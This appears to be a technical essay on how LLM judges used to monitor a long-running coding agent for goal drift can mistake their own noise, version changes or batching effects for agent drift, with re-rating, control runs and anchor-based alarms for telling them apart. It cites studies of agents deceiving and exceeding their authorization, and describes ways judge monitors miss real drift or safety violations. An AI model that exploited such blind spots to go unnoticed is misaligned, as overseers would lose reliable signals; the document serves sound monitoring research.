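In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI models rated one startup's description on ten criteria from 0 to 100, 30 times with the criteria rated together and 30 times with them rated separately. The average score differed significantly between the two formats in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and criterion. The largest difference was about 15 points, for GPT-4o on how well the description was structured. Changing the order of the criteria shifted all ten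 scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only five for GPT-5 and four for GPT-5 mini. The newer models may be less sensitive to order, but a single description is little evidence for that.

Those scores all concerned the same item, but a prompt with several steps to rate is closer to the case studied in *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), where a model grades many independent items at once. A verdict could change with the order of the items, the item's own position, and which other items were in the prompt. Taking a majority vote over nine orders of the same items still left 52% to 60% of the changes. Even the majority verdict from 15 random batches disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions. Xie and Alanwar edited the model's replies and found that both its earlier verdicts and the text of the neighboring items influenced later verdicts, so hiding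 the earlier scores would remove only part of the effect.

They also explain why a small effect on scores can have a large effect on yes/no verdicts. Under their model, the share of verdicts that change grows with the square root of the variance that the other items add. Suppose a run's step scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge labels a step "off goal" if its score is below the average. If the other steps in the prompt shift each score randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, they add only 1% to the variance, but two random batches would give different verdicts on about 4.5% of the steps. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the added variance is four times as large, and the share of changed verdicts doubles to about 9%.

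Two other studies put several criteria into one call. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), this lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more permissive, while GPT-OSS-20B changed less. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the size of the effect depended on the task. With five criteria per call on coding-agent runs, the overall scores of Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 were 20 to 35 points lower than with one criterion per call. On research reports, with up to four criteria per call, no score changed by more than 6.5 points.

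Joint rating may also have advantages. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies in which models judged more reliably when they saw several items together, and it applies the idea to whole runs, scoring where the first error occurs in each. Comparison can help a judge that has no clear standard for a 6. But the paper also reports that learning from earlier examples in the prompt caused a failure, which its method has to correct. Joint rating may be a good way to find the worst of 20 steps, but in a drift curve, each step's score would depend on which steps shared its prompt, so the curve could jump where one batch ends and the next begins.

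### Sequential effects in human raters

When people rate items one after another, their earlier ratings also affect their later ones. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reviews studies of sports judges, courts, loan officers and recruiters. In figure skating, performing one place later improved a competitor's percentile by 2% on average. Decisions in courts and loan reviews tended to be the opposite of the previous one. Other studies found assimilation, in which a rating moves toward the previous ones, or contrast, in which it moves away from them.

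One explanation is that people rate items relative to those they have already seen. In Wang and Pananjady's model, the score for item t is

y(t) = x(t, r) + ε(t)

Here r is the item's rank among the first t items, x is a function that increases with rank, and ε is noise. The first skater has nobody to be compared with, so a judge who doesn't know the field tends to be cautious.

A language model in a long conversation has the same information and could rate in the same way. If it did, a mediocre step would get a higher score after 50 bad steps than after 50 good ones, and the judge would partly hide goal drift by adjusting to the agent's lower standard. With assimilation, low scores would instead lead to more low scores, and the drift would look worse than it was. Which effect is more likely for adherence ratings is unclear, and Temkit's results don't settle it because the direction of the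 shift is in doubt. The comparison with people also doesn't apply to fresh calls, because the judge has no earlier items to compare with.

### Long run histories

Temkit tested sessions with up to about 50 earlier judgments, and there is no evidence on longer ones. If the whole billing run were rated in a single conversation, the last step would come after 1,999 earlier judgments. There is more evidence on long inputs, which affect a judge even in a fresh call if the script includes the run's history.

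In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges label each step of a tool-using agent as helpful, neutral or harmful. On the longest quarter of the runs, their accuracy per step was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower, and their accuracy at finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Gemini's accuracy, however, stayed fairly stable when it could reason before answering. Longer runs may also contain harder tasks, so length may not be the cause. Judges commonly confused acceptable exploration with pointless repetition, a distinction that an adherence judge often has to make.

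*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two agent runs. Their accuracy was stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, and several judges did worse than chance on the longest runs. When a user changed the request partway through, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan.

Stronger judges may handle long inputs better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers to questions about long documents and other long inputs. GPT-5.6 chose correctly about 81% of the time at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A small model, Kev-4B, fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 44% at 64,000, though the 44% figure comes from only nine items.

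At 500 tokens per step, the billing agent's record reaches 64,000 tokens at step 128, so even the longest of these inputs covers only the beginning of the run. The results also concern accuracy, so they can't show whether a longer history would raise or lower adherence scores.

### Fresh calls and their cost

Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, but expects this to cost more because the calls can't use prompt caching. Prompt caching reuses stored results for the beginning of a prompt, and providers usually charge less for the reused part. Xie and Alanwar also recommend rating ambiguous items one at a time, but they point out that caching the beginning of the prompt avoids most of the extra cost.

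This also works for a run's history if the script puts the rubric, the goal and the agent's record first and the request to rate the latest step last. The prompt for step 1,200 then begins with everything the judge read for step 1,199 except the request. It contains no earlier ratings, yet the server has to process only about 500 new tokens of the record. The whole billing run would need about 1 million new tokens, plus about 1 billion cached ones. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the run would cost as much as about 100 million new tokens, which is still about five times the cost of sending only the latest 20 steps. The last prompts would also be too long for many judges.

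But leaving out history can hide errors from the judge. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted errors into correct runs of a simulated customer-service agent. Some of the errors left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these errors, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because its input was the same in both cases. When the same model received the steps and checked each one, it caught all of these errors and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

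The billing judge has the same problem if its prompt leaves out the company's approval of the logging change, however many fresh calls the team makes. The script could add a short list of approvals and goal changes to every prompt, which would keep the prompt's length nearly constant. The list should quote the company's messages or record the agent's actions without comment. If the judge writes the list itself and adds remarks such as "the agent has begun to wander", its earlier opinions will influence the next rating.

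## How much of an apparent goal drift can come from the judge

Falling adherence scores show that the agent drifted only if three conditions hold: the judge applied the same standard throughout, the fall is larger than judge noise would produce, and early and late steps are comparable, so that equal adherence earns an equal score at either end of the run. If any of these is false, the scores can fall even though the agent has not changed.

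Suppose the billing agent serves its goal equally well at all 2,000 steps, and a careful human panel would give every step an 8. The judge's noise is independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, close to the 0.43 that Sunkavalli's essay audit implies for a ten-point scale. An alarm goes off whenever a score is below 6.5. The results for this agent are illustrative, since they are derived from these assumptions rather than measured.

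### Noise over 2,000 steps

A team can summarize a drift curve by fitting a straight line to it and reporting how far the line falls from the first step to the last. The standard error of the line's slope is the noise, σ, divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the step numbers from their midpoint. For n evenly spaced steps, that sum is about n³/12. Multiplying the slope by n gives the change over the whole run:

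SE(fitted change) = n × σ / √(n³/12) = σ × √(12/n) = 0.5 × √(12/2,000) ≈ 0.04

Noise alone would therefore rarely move the fitted change by more than 0.08 points in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. For this run, that is 0.11 points. Independent noise of this size is a poor explanation for a fitted fall of even half a point.

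The alarm on single scores is much less reliable. The threshold of 6.5 is three standard deviations below 8, and a normally distributed score falls below it with a probability of 0.00135. The chance of at least one such score in 2,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^2,000 ≈ 93%

Half of runs like this one would have a false alarm by about step 500. In a run of 100 steps, the chance is only 13%, so a threshold that worked well in short trials can fail on a long run with the same agent and judge. If the judge rates each step three times and the script averages the ratings, the standard deviation falls to 0.5/√3 = 0.29. This puts the threshold 5.2 standard deviations away and reduces the chance of a false alarm in the whole run to about 0.02%. Ayyagari found a similar contrast in real verdicts, which flipped on individual items, though the flips mostly averaged out in the main judge's rankings.

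The 0.02% depends heavily on the assumption of normal noise. Suppose the judge gives a step an 8 in 97.1% of its calls and a 5 in the other 2.9%, because its reasoning occasionally reaches a different conclusion. The standard deviation is still 0.5, but about 57 of the 2,000 single scores would set off the alarm. Averaging three ratings would still leave about five false alarms, since two 5s and an 8 average 6. A judge that returned only 7s, 8s and 9s could have the same standard deviation and never set off the alarm. A team that uses an alarm on single scores therefore needs to know how often its judge makes large errors, which it can't determine from the standard deviation alone.

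Repeated checking also causes false alarms in more sophisticated tests. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored a judge in a common way, testing the gap between its recent scores and human scores for the same items at the 5% level every time a new score arrived. In simulated streams where nothing changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries. The 5% error rate applies to a single test whose timing is chosen in advance, but each stream could be tested roughly 240 times.

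### A stricter judge from step 1,001

Suppose the provider updates the judge halfway through the run and the new version scores every step 1.33 points lower, the largest version shift in Sunkavalli's audit. The first half of the curve then averages 8 and the second half 6.67.

The slope of a fitted line is the covariance between position and score, divided by the variance of position. If positions run from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. A drop of d points at position p gives a covariance of −d × p × (1 − p)/2, so

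fitted change = −6 × p × (1 − p) × d

At p = 0.5 this is −1.5d, or about −2.0 points. The line falls further than the scores did because it can only approximate a sudden drop by sloping through both halves of the run. It overstates the size of any update between 21% and 79% of the way through a run and understates the size of an earlier or later one.

The fitted fall is more than 40 times its standard error, so a significance test would leave no doubt that the scores fell. The test cannot show whether the agent or the judge caused the fall, because the formula gives the same result if the agent's adherence drops by 1.33 points at step 1,001. Rating more steps would make it look more certain that the agent had drifted, even if only the judge had changed.

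Changing the rubric can shift a judge's scores as much as changing the model version. Li had one model score the same items under the original prompt and under a stricter one that reserved the top score for flawless work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stricter prompt lowered eight of the nine average scores by 0.04 to 0.23 and raised the ninth by 0.025. The largest drop would be 2.3 points on a ten-point scale.

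Li also simulated how often a monitoring system would mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. In 60 streams, only the judge changed, by 0.25 on the same scale. The system could compare the judge with human scores on a fixed set of items, but it rescored too few to detect the change quickly. It reported that the product had become worse in 48 of the 60 streams for chatbot answers and in 58 of 60 for summaries. These were single answers with an artificial shift, so the numbers do not carry over to agent runs. The simulation does show that checking the judge is not enough if the system raises an alarm about the product before the check detects the change.

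The same mistake can happen with human raters. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas from 0 to 10, then tuned the system to those ratings and had the same people rate its new selection. The median gap between the two rounds was 23 days, about as long as the billing agent's run. The average rating of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, which looked like progress. But each researcher had also rated one unchanged idea in both rounds, and its average rose by 0.44. Correcting for that increase eliminated the system's gain. The increase was uncertain (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the study is better evidence that the gain was unproven than that the raters had become more lenient.

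### When early and late steps are not comparable

A judge that applies a fixed standard can still produce falling scores if it is stricter with a kind of step that becomes more common later in the run. Suppose it gives migration steps an average of 8.2 and cleanup steps 7.4, although the panel would give both an 8. If cleanup makes up 10% of the steps early in the run and 60% late in it, the average score falls from 8.12 to 7.72. This 0.4-point drop is ten times the standard error of the fitted change, and it would appear even if every call used the same version of the judge with a fresh prompt.

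The judge's input can also change during the run, for example when its prompt includes the growing history. *Drift No More?* also gives the judge a reference response for each turn, which provides a standard for comparison but does not make the prompts equally long. If a judge rates all the steps in one conversation, Temkit's results suggest that carry-over might shift the curve once, near the start.

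Missing scores can also create false trends. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used several judges to look for lies in stored agent runs. The script could not read some of the replies from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and recorded them as "no lie". Excluding these replies brought the deception rate measured with Haiku closer to the rate measured with the main judge. If unreadable replies became more common as a run's history grew, a default score of 0 would create a false decline in the drift curve, and a default of 10 would hide a real one.

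A low score may also reflect a broken tool or test environment. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that a single drift score can't show whether the run was valid or which failure occurred. It distinguishes an agent whose later context no longer contains the goal from one that still has the goal in context but has lost track of which objects it applies to. Its system also marks a run as invalid when the surrounding software misbehaves. Without this check, a team could mistake network failures for goal drift.

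### Errors that neighboring steps share

The standard error of 0.04 assumes that the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next. Carry-over would break this assumption, and so would rating steps in batches. It can fail even when each step is rated in a fresh call, because agents tend to do similar things in succession, and a judge that misreads one logging edit is likely to misread the next.

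Suppose the correlation between the errors of neighboring steps is ρ = 0.5, and it halves with each further step to 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The variance of an average of n scores then includes the shared part of every pair:

V(mean) ≈ (σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + ...) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the last factor is 3, so the 2,000 ratings are only as informative as about 667 independent ones. The standard error of the fitted change rises by a factor of √3, from 0.04 to 0.07. That is still small, so moderate correlation between neighboring ratings cannot explain a fall of 2 points, but a team that ignores the correlation will report too many small drifts as significant.

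Errors shared by the whole run are far more damaging to the average. If every score contains the same error u as well as its own noise, the average of n scores has the variance

V(mean) = V(u) + σ²/n

In Sunkavalli's audit, severity varied between judges with a standard deviation equivalent to 0.64 points on a ten-point scale. If a team picks one judge at random from such a group, the average of that judge's 2,000 scores has a standard deviation of √(0.64² + 0.5²/2,000), which is still 0.64, because only the second term shrinks as the number of scores grows. By the same formula, averaging two ratings, one from each of two randomly chosen judges, would estimate the true level more precisely than the 2,000 scores from one judge.

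A constant error cancels when a team subtracts the scores for one part of the run from those for another, which is in effect what fitting a line does. Kaplan relies on the same cancellation to compare models before and after retraining. With the judge that becomes stricter at step 1,001, only the scores from that step onward contain the error, so subtracting the earlier scores from them leaves the whole error in the result.

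### Which judge errors mislead which measure

Which of these errors matter depends on the drift measure. The table applies four measures to the same 2,000-step run with independent, normally distributed noise. In the first three columns of results, the agent's true adherence stays at 8. In the last column, the judge is steady and the agent actually gets worse.

| Measure | Noise only | Judge 1 point too strict throughout | Judge 1.33 points stricter from step 1,001 | Agent 1.33 points worse from step 26 |
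|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Fitted change over the run | 0 ± 0.04 | 0 ± 0.04 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Chance of at least one score below 6.5 | 93% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Chance of five scores in a row below 6.5 | almost 0% | 16% | 99% | almost 100% |

The average is very precise but includes any error in the judge's severity. The fitted change is unaffected by constant severity but exaggerates a shift in severity midway through the run. The first low score is nearly useless as evidence on a run this long, since one appears in every column. Requiring five low scores in a row filters out independent noise, but it works less well if neighboring errors are strongly correlated and offers almost no protection against a judge that changes midway.

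The last column shows that a fitted line can also miss real drift. When the agent gets worse after only 25 steps, almost the whole run is at the lower level, so the line is nearly flat. Such early drift is plausible. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models continue from different points in a real coding session and measured persona drift, a change in how much a model's replies sound like those of a neutral assistant. After 5 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies were 0.04 points less assistant-like than in a comparison condition, on a scale from 0 to 3. After 25 steps, the gap was 0.68 points, and in later measurements, up to step 1,500, it stayed between 0.60 and 1.00. A line fitted from step 25 onward would have shown little change.

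Counting negative drift as zero, as Arike and colleagues did in their trading simulation, would turn noise in judge scores into sizable apparent drift. For the unchanged billing agent, the difference between one early and one late score has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 points. Keeping the falls and counting the rises as zero gives an average apparent drift of 0.28 points, and adding more pairs of scores would not reduce it.

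### Judge errors that hide real drift

A judge that becomes more lenient can cancel a real decline. If the agent's adherence falls steadily by 2 points over the run and a judge update at step 1,001 raises all later scores by 1.33, the fitted change is zero. Someone who plots the scores could still notice the decline, because the curve would fall, jump and fall again. Li points out that a more lenient judge can't set off an alarm that responds only to falling scores. In that study, a real version change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash raised eight of nine average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale.

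Judges may also score too leniently when an agent goes wrong. *Aligning Agents via Planning* reports that judges often fail to penalize a safety violation at the end of a run if it follows harmless, successful turns. They also tended to reward unnecessary tool calls over efficient direct answers, so an agent that drifted into pointless activity could keep its high scores. Both errors would flatten the late part of a drift curve, where a decline is most likely to show.

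In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second language model audited some of the judge's positive scores against the record of the run. It found 143 that the record did not support, most often for agents stuck in a loop. In other cases, the judge had counted text that only looked like a tool call as work the agent had done. The audit covered only positive scores that met certain trigger rules, so it does not give an overall error rate or show whether the judge was too harsh elsewhere. The auditor may also have made errors.

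Partial failures are especially easy to miss. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a language-model judge scored 100 agent runs for adherence to particular values, giving each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Overall agreement was good (rank correlation 0.91), but the most common disagreement was a 1 from the humans and a 2 from the judge. An agent that went from fully meeting its criteria to half meeting them would therefore still get full marks on some of them. Kaplan notes that yes/no labels have a similar problem, because a reply can become more self-serving and still count as acceptable.

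A judge that does not know the goal can't detect drift from it. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer-use runs, some of them paired with a slightly altered instruction that the agent's work no longer matched. When Qwen 3.6 27B did not get the instruction, it labeled 98.9% of the runs as successful, whether or not they matched it. A script that drops the oldest part of a long prompt to save space could remove the goal, and the curve of the judge's ratings would then be high and flat.

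### What studies of agent runs have measured

No published study appears to have measured what share of an agent's apparent goal drift came from the judge. In their trading studies, Arike et al. and Menon et al. avoid the question by calculating drift from purchases and holdings. *AgentHorizon* focuses on runs that narrowly miss the request, and its paired analysis explicitly excludes gradual drift.

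The judge's contribution is easier to interpret in points on the rating scale than as a percentage of the apparent drift. The percentage also depends on how much the agent changed, so a figure from one study would not apply to another. For example, the judge update at step 1,001 adds 2 points to the fitted fall. If the agent's adherence also falls steadily by 1 point, the judge accounts for two-thirds of the total. If adherence falls by 4 points, the judge accounts for one-third. If adherence improves by 1 point, the fitted fall is only 1 point, and the judge's contribution is twice that.

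Several studies have measured parts of the problem on agent runs, and two of them repeated the ratings. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) scored runs from three tasks twice and found rank correlations of 0.76 for how well the agent's skills could be executed and 0.61 for their safety. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70 for nearly all of its measures. Alpha was highest for concrete measures such as efficiency (0.93) and tool selection (0.91), and lower for plan quality and logical consistency. Adherence ratings are probably closer to the second group. Neither result measures judge drift, because repeated runs of one judge at about the same time share the same severity.

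Other studies replaced the judge. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash score the same 2,070 runs on three measures. The two judges' scores, averaged over each combination of model and agent software, correlated at 0.95 or more, but their average levels differed. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, changing the judge altered the deception rates but not the direction of any tested comparison between conditions. Both results suggest that comparing two agents under one judge is safer than comparing a score with a fixed threshold such as 6.5. They do not show that comparing early and late steps is equally safe, because the judge may treat the two differently.

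Judges agree far less about why an agent strayed. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), three judges examined 600 runs in which an agent had gone beyond what it was allowed to do. Their agreement on the reason for the first such action was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.085 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper treats this result as exploratory and reports no comparison with human raters for it. A judge's written explanation is therefore weak evidence that a low score reflects real drift.

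Kaplan estimated how much of the noise in before-and-after comparisons came from the judge. Two small chat models answered the same questions before and after retraining, and a judge model sorted the answers into aligned and misaligned. The judge caused 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from randomness in the chat models' answers. When Kaplan sampled the same model twice, so that the true difference was zero, the measured rate of self-interested answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The study did not involve long runs, and it used the same judge model throughout, so it could not have detected judge drift.

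*ContextEcho* comes closest to estimating how much apparent drift can come from the judge. Ding and colleagues extended their measurements to 57 coding sessions and compared Claude Sonnet 5's replies after real session history with its replies after meaningless filler of the same length. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies after real history 0.165 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3. When four more judges scored replies, some judges rated those after real history lower on average and others rated them higher. Across all five judges, the combined gap was about 0.03 points, or 1% of the scale, and the combined result for Sonnet 4.6 and a GPT judge was indistinguishable from zero.

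A drift of 5% or 6% of the scale can depend entirely on which judge measures it. The estimate that the main judge produced about 80% of the gap (0.135 of 0.165 points) is less certain, because it treats the five-judge average as the truth, and nobody checked that average against human ratings. The gap also concerns how assistant-like the replies sounded, which an agent can change while still pursuing its goal.

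Larger differences were more consistent across judges. All the judges rated Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In an earlier check on a single session, the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.80 in Sonnet 4.6's ratings and −0.20 in GPT-5's, so the two judges appeared to disagree about the direction. But each figure came from five replies per condition, and some of GPT-5's output had been cut off. With 125 replies per condition and complete output, the gap was 0.90 in Sonnet 4.6's ratings and 0.82 in GPT-5's.

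Agreement between judges can be just as misleading in a small sample. For DeepSeek V3, both judges initially found a gap of −1.00, meaning that real session history made the replies more assistant-like. A repeat with 125 replies per condition gave gaps of 0.44 and 0.54, in the opposite direction. Both judges had first scored the same few replies, so anything unusual about that sample affected both results. The repeat also used a different hosting provider, which may explain some of the change.

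## Tests that separate a changed agent from a changed judge

During the live billing run, the judge rates step 1 in the first week and step 2,000 in the third. Because later steps are also rated later, a change in the agent and a change in the judge can produce the same rating curve. After the run, the team can tell the two apart by rating the saved steps again.

### Re-rating a finished run

The team rates all 2,000 steps in random order with one snapshot of the judge, making a fresh call for each step. Each call should reuse the prompt from the live run, because information about later steps would change the judge's task.

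The random order protects the result even if the provider changes the judge during the re-rating. Suppose the judge becomes 1.33 points stricter after 1,000 calls. If the team had rated the steps in their original order, this would add about 2 points to the fitted fall. In random order, the lower scores are scattered across the run and act as extra noise. For an agent with constant adherence, the expected fitted change is still zero, and its standard error rises only from 0.04 to 0.06. The change in the judge is also easy to detect, because the first 1,000 and the last 1,000 ratings cover similar mixes of steps and would have nearly equal averages if the judge had stayed the same.

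The team can also subtract the new scores from the live ones. If both sets came from fresh calls with the same prompts, true adherence cancels:

Y(live) − Y(re-rated) = S(live version) − S(re-rating version) + noise

If a judge update at step 1,001 caused the ratings to fall, the re-rated curve is flat and the difference (original rating minus re-rating) drops by 1.33 points at that step, with a standard error of about 0.03. If the agent drifted under an unchanged judge, the re-rated curve falls and the difference stays flat. Re-rating a random sample of 200 steps would require a tenth as many ratings and still estimate the fitted change in the re-rated curve with a standard error of 0.12.

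Re-rating does not remove errors that depend on the step itself, including any caused by the longer history in a late step's prompt. Judges in *AgentProcessBench* and *Aligning Agents via Planning* were less accurate on long runs. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a run to fail, identified the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Part of that decline is unavoidable because longer runs have more steps to choose from. To check the effect of history length, the team could rate a sample of late steps twice, once with the full history and once with a shortened version that keeps the goal and all approvals.

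The rubric can have a similar effect. The main labeling rule in *AgentProcessBench* carries an error forward to later steps, while a variant rates each step independently. Under a rule like the first, one mistake at step 600 could lower the ratings for hundreds of steps, even if the agent made no further mistakes. Re-rating the run with the same rule would reproduce the drop.

### Control runs

A control run is a run whose adherence is known to be constant, so any trend in its scores comes from the judge. The team could write a script that moves 2,000 similar billing functions to the new library, one per step, and have the judge rate the result under the same rubric. The corrected change is then

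corrected change = change in the agent's run − change in the control run

If the agent's scores fall by 1.4 points and the control's by 0.5, subtracting the control's fall leaves 0.9 points. If the noise in the two falls is independent, the standard error of this difference is √2 × 0.04, or about 0.06. The baseline runs of Arike and colleagues are not controls in this sense, because the agent's adherence could have changed during them.

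Mohammadi's customer-service test shows how to build controls with known answers. A scripted agent follows a correct six-step procedure, and a program inserts one error at a known step and replays the run, so each faulty run has a correct original. Mohammadi measures how often the judge flags the faulty runs minus how often it flags their originals. For one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was about zero because it flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every correct run, so the 99% alone would be misleading.

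In the same study, a judge's scores changed although its model and prompt did not. In August, the judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the errors that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of error. In October, on a newer version of the software that runs the model, it flagged 20% to 26%. The difference in flag rate between these runs and the correct originals stayed at zero, as expected because the judge saw identical inputs for both, so this result doesn't show that controls correct every change in a judge. When the judge saw every step, the software update changed only 8 of 400 decisions.

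A control is useful only if the judge treats it like the real run. Mohammadi also had a language model handle 60 customer requests. A rule-based check marked 13 of these runs as faulty, and the judge flagged 6 of those 13 when its prompt included the steps. It had caught 44 of the 50 scripted runs with the same kind of fault, stopping too early. Similarly, a control made of 2,000 tidy migration steps might not show how the judge scores messy cleanup work.

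### A check that needs no judge

The team can also compare the scores with a number that a program computes directly from the run. For the billing agent, this could be the share of edited files that use neither payment library, much as Menon and colleagues used investment shares in the trading simulation. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* uses a program to check the agent's predictions instead. The agent must log a prediction before it acts, and the program compares it with what happens.

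A fixed program applies the same standard at step 1 and step 2,000, but it covers only what its rules describe. Mohammadi's rule-based check caught every example of four types of error but no examples of the other two. An extra rule about the order of actions caught all 50 examples of one missed type without flagging any correct scripted runs. But it flagged 27 of the 47 language-model runs that the original rules had passed, so a rule that looks perfect on scripted runs can be too rigid for a real agent.

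When live scores fall, the three checks together narrow down the cause:

| Re-rated scores | Control run | Program's count | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Flat | The judge changed during the live run |
| Fall | Falls | Flat | The judge scores late steps lower, perhaps because of longer prompts |
| Fall | Flat | Gets worse | The agent drifted |
| Fall | Flat | Flat | The agent drifted in a way the program misses, or the judge is stricter with the kind of work done late in the run |

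The last row is the hardest to resolve and would require a human panel to rate a sample of early and late steps. The table assumes that the team rates the control run in the same session as the re-rated steps.

### Anchor items during a live run

A team that may need to stop the agent can't wait three weeks for these checks. Li proposes a method for live monitoring of products such as chatbots. Before monitoring begins, people give a fixed set of "anchor" items trusted labels that never change. At regular intervals, the system sends a randomly chosen anchor to the current judge to score. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so Li argues that only a change in the judge can move their scores.

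With the judge's score y and the human label h both on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (y − h + 1)/2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human label agree, and a lower value means the judge is stricter than the human label. The baseline, q, is the average gap over all anchors before monitoring starts. If the judge was already somewhat strict, q is below 0.5, and the test measures only changes from q.

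The system then places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has become stricter. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

e = 1 + λ × (q − g)

λ is the size of the bet. A second series, with a minus sign in place of the plus, bets that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, q − g averages zero and each bet is fair. The system sets λ from earlier anchors only, because a bet chosen after seeing the result would not be fair. It also limits λ so that the stake can't become negative.

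These rules make the stake safe to check after every anchor. A gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could plan to stop at $20 and end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in fair games. Li's alarm goes off when either stake reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria the judge scores and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For one adherence score and an α of 10%, the threshold is 20. Each of the two stakes has at most a 5% chance of reaching it by accident, however long the monitoring lasts.

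Suppose the billing judge normally agrees with the human labels on average, so q = 0.5, and an update makes it 1.33 points stricter on a ten-point scale. With λ at its limit of 2, the first six anchors after the update might look like this:

| Human label | Judge's score | Gap g | Multiplier e | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
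| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.3 | 1.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 2.02 |

The stake doubles in six anchors. If the pattern repeats, it passes 20 at the 25th anchor, or about 125 steps after the update if the system sends one anchor every five steps. Detection would usually take longer, because λ has to grow first. Li sets λ to roughly the average of the past values of q − g divided by the average of their squares. For the six anchors above, this gives 7.3, so λ would be at its limit. But after 1,000 steps without a change, the average would include 200 older values near zero, and λ would rise slowly.

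### Deciding between the agent and the judge

The product has its own alarm, which goes off when a similar betting statistic shows that its scores have fallen below their normal level. A stricter judge can trigger this alarm too, sometimes before it triggers the anchor alarm. Li therefore adds a guard window of W items and returns one of three verdicts:

- "None" if neither alarm goes off.
- "Judge" if the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or no more than W items after it.
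- "System" if the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not go off by the end of the window.

In the billing run, the agent takes the place of the product. If the agent's alarm goes off at step 1,150 and the anchor alarm at step 1,300, the verdict is "judge" with a 300-step window, but with a 100-step window the team wrongly attributes the fall to the agent. A longer window prevents more of these mistakes, but the team has to wait longer before it can attribute a fall to the agent.

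When both the anchor alarm and the product alarm go off, the verdict is "judge" even if the agent has also become worse, because Li reasons that a changed judge makes the product alarm untrustworthy. This is a bigger problem on a long run, where an anchor alarm at step 200 would also turn a product alarm at step 1,900 into a "judge" verdict. After any anchor alarm, the team needs to set a new baseline and restart both statistics.

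### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries of online posts, each with 1,498 items. Every simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change started at item 300. The system had 200 anchors and sent one every five items.

| What changed | Verdict counted | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model, more lenient | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
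| Judge prompt, stricter (W = 50) | Judge | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Judge prompt, stricter (W = 300) | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product only | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | Judge (false alarm) | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The false-alarm rate of 3% is far below the 75% for repeated z-tests on the chatbot streams. The Page–Hinkley test, a more conservative standard method, had a false-alarm rate of 8% but detected the change of judge model in only 8% of the chatbot streams.

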